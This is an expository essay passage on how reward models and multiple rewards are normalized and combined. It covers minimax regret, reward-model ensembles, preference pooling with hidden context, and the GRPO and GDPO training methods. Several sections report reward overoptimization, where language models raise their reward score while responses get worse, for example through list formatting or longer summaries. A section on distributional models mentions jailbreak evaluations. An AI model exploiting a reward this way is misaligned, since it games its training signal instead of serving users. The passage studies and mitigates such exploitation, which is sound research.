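Minimax regret removes the zero points in a more principled way. An option's regret on a hypothesis is the best option's value minus its own, so a constant added to every option's value on that hypothesis cancels out. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied this rule in 2009 to agents that plan with partly known rewards and ask questions to narrow them down.

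In the care home, plan A's largest regret is r and plan B's is 3, so the assistant chooses A if r is below 3 and B if it is above. The scale factor matters as much as before, and the credences still don't matter. The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. If r is 4, the assistant chooses B. But if another plan becomes available that has a comfort score of 12 and publishes the residents' medical records, making it 20 comfort points worse than plan A on privacy, the best available comfort rises from 10 to 12. B's largest regret then rises to 5 while A's stays at 4, so the assistant switches to A.

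Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik's Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (2020) brings the credences back. The agent maximizes

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average value in the worst cases),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the worst cases are a fixed share of the posterior, such as the worst 10 per cent. A hypothesis with a credence of 0.001 can fill only a hundredth of that share. In one version of the method, the agent first subtracts the value of the demonstrator's own behaviour on each hypothesis, so arbitrary constants cancel.

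Suppose λ is one half, the share is 10 per cent and the demonstrator runs the home by plan C. The assistant then chooses plan B if r is above about 1.69, far below the 7.71 that a plain average requires. If the demonstrator uses plan A, the threshold is about 18.4, because the assistant treats any loss of comfort from plan A as a bad case. A demonstrator's behaviour is easier to defend as a reference than an arbitrary constant in the code, because it is a fact about someone. But caution relative to that behaviour favours whatever the demonstrator already does.

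### Several models of the same preferences

Developers of language models often train them with a reward model, a network that scores responses. They fit it to comparisons in which people say which of two responses is better. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response y₂ to response y₁, given prompt x, is

1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))).

Only the difference between the two scores appears, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change how well they fit the data. The constant can be different for every prompt.

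The formula fixes a scale, since a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. But these odds measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If residents pick the warmer of two rooms 99 times in 100, the fitted difference is 4.6. If they pick the more private of two rooms 75 times in 100, the difference is only 1.1, even though those who want privacy may want it far more than anyone wants the extra warmth.

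The constant added to a single reward model's scores doesn't affect which response to a prompt scores highest, but constants matter when developers combine several models by a cautious rule. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a minimum or median across models is meaningless if each model has its own constant. During training, they add a small penalty on the square of R(x, y₁) + R(x, y₂), which pushes the midpoint of each compared pair towards zero. This gives the models a common zero point without changing their scales. A plain average doesn't need this step, but models with larger score differences still have more influence on it.

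An earlier system, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), also normalized the scale. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a game-playing agent or a simulated robot and said which showed better behaviour. Several networks learned a reward from resampled versions of these judgements, and the system normalized each network's output separately before averaging them. If each normalization gives the outputs the same standard deviation, as the paper describes for the final reward, this is variance normalization with equal credences. Every network then has equal influence on the average, including one that learned little from the data and whose small outputs are mostly noise.

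Christiano and colleagues call normalization a typical preprocessing step that is especially appropriate here because comparisons don't determine the position of the rewards. That explains why they could choose a convention, but it doesn't favour equal variance over equal range. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) give a purely practical reason in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Every 100,000 steps, they normalized their reward model to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 across the clips that people had judged. They chose 0.05 by experiment, and the choice mattered because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards.

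Variance normalization is less controversial here than it was for comfort and privacy. The networks in such an ensemble are rival estimates of the same set of judgements, just as Tomasik's figures are estimates of the amount of neural firing in an elephant. Normalizing them is therefore closer to calibrating thermometers than to weighing moral theories.

Two studies from 2023 tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimization, in which a language model's score keeps rising while its responses get worse. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had a large reward model stand in for human judges and label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five smaller reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and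 combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat a single model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the mean eventually got worse, but those chosen by the two more cautious rules didn't. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which made it perform noticeably worse. Such a penalty makes the scale of the rewards matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight.

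Coste and colleagues don't describe any step for aligning the models' zero points before taking the minimum. Their models differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data, so their zero points may have ended up close together. The experiment therefore doesn't show that taking the minimum would be safe for models that began further apart.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied reward models that started further apart. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch and then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per task. These reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but two built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue.

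Ensembles of five reward models with different origins did best. With the largest reward models choosing among summaries, an even larger reward model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a summary from the unimproved system 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles with a common origin and 85.3 per cent for single models. When the zero points were aligned, the rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

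The ensembles still shared errors. After training for helpfulness, about half the responses were in list form, compared with about 8 per cent in the human data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and less specific. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so no choice of scale factors, zero points or credences could have prevented them. This result is more pessimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, and it is based on human judgements for two of its three tasks.

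Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers and found that it performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs that attach small trainable modules to a shared network, average the parameters of several reward models, or route each prompt to specialized parts of one model. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives the same scores as averaging their unnormalized outputs. Designs that share a network give up separate pretraining, which helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

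### Pooling people with different aims

Developers usually combine comparisons from many people into one dataset and fit a single reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what that model learns when those people want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received.

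A reward model fitted to raters' pairwise comparisons provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score that gives an option a point for each rival it beats. Here the count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the alternatives, and a model flexible enough to assign any score to any response.

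Suppose 72 per cent of the care home's raters compare plans by comfort and 28 per cent by privacy, choosing at random when they are indifferent. Plan A wins 75.5 per cent of its comparisons with the other plans and plan B wins 75.0 per cent, so the reward model ranks A slightly higher. The ranking would be the same whether privacy was worth one comfort point or a thousand, because the raters would give the same answers. Pooling the data therefore sets the scale without anyone choosing r.

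Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count normalizes each utility by replacing it with its percentile among all the alternatives in the same context, then averages the percentiles. This prevents fanaticism by bounding every hypothesis's influence, but it discards the sizes of the gaps between utilities. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms the few who needed the information.

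The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited samples. Fitting a model to the comparisons does recover this ranking in special cases, such as when the context adds random noise with the same distribution to every alternative. But the fitted model can rank some pairs incorrectly even when the majority favours the option with the higher average utility in every pair.

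Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to predict a distribution of scores for each response. They used a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A cautious system can judge each response by a low score in its distribution, in this case the 1st percentile.

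| Training data and rule | Jailbreaks where the model preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, lowest hundredth | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging responses by the lowest hundredth of their reward distributions more than halved the rate of harmful preferences without lowering accuracy, which is useful for a filter. However, comparisons can't establish how to convert between helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so the position of the lowest hundredth depends partly on the form of distribution the designers chose.

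### Adding up several rewards

Developers who know which aims they are combining can score each one separately and add the scores. Many train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. For each response, GRPO sums the response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that response.

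Because GRPO normalizes after adding, it leaves the exchange rate between the rewards as it was. If the five care-home plans were five responses, with privacy scored as 0 or 1, r would still be 1. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, instead normalize each reward within the group before adding. For reward k, with weight wₖ, a response's total advantage is

Σₖ wₖ · (rewardₖ − meanₖ) / (standard deviationₖ).

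A final step rescales the totals across all prompts in a batch, which doesn't affect the balance between rewards. The method is variance normalization, with the designer's weights in place of credences. It again gives an r of 6.66 on the five plans.

Liu and colleagues justify the change by arguing that it preserves information. Suppose there are two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and two responses per prompt. GRPO gives the responses advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. The new method doubles the advantages in the second case, where one response is better on both rewards. The paper also claims an improvement when three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The advantages for each reward are not zero, but they cancel when added because the second reward is the exact opposite of the first.

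The experiments trained models to call software tools in the right format and to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives some of the results, including two for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tools | Average accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tools | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
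| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures in each case here, and in most of the paper's other comparisons. But both methods reduced accuracy on AIME while shortening answers. Whether the shorter answers were worth the lost accuracy depends on how much users value brevity, which the experiments didn't measure.

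The designers' weights expressed such priorities poorly. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that the model satisfies the easier reward first, whatever its weight.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7 per cent, and 12.3 per cent of its answers were over the limit. This condition changes what the reward measures, so a short wrong answer gets no reward, and no rescaling of the original two rewards would have the same effect.

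Other developers soon adopted the method. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to design molecules, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) to train models that search for information, and *APE* (2026) to improve prompts for image generators. The last two repeat the argument that separate normalization preserves information about each reward. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into computer programs, gives a reason closer to the philosophers' idea of an equal say. If rewards are summed before they are normalized, one with high variance can dominate the others even when the designer meant several to count.

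That is a good reason to correct accidental differences in units, but GDPO also removes real differences in stakes because it scales each prompt separately. In the tool-calling task, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1. Suppose that, for one prompt, two responses score 3 for correctness but break the format, and two others score 2.9 and keep it. With equal weights, the normalized rewards cancel, and training favours neither pair. The same happens if the well-formatted responses score −3 for correctness, meaning their tool calls are completely wrong. Adding the raw rewards would favour the well-formatted responses in the first case, by 3.9 to 3, and the correct ones in the second, by 3 to −2.

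Dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the whole batch would keep these differences between prompts, much as variance voting let the number of people on the trolley track affect the decision. But the scale would still depend on the model's current behaviour. As training made nearly all responses well formatted, the standard deviation of the format reward would shrink, so each remaining formatting mistake would count for more.
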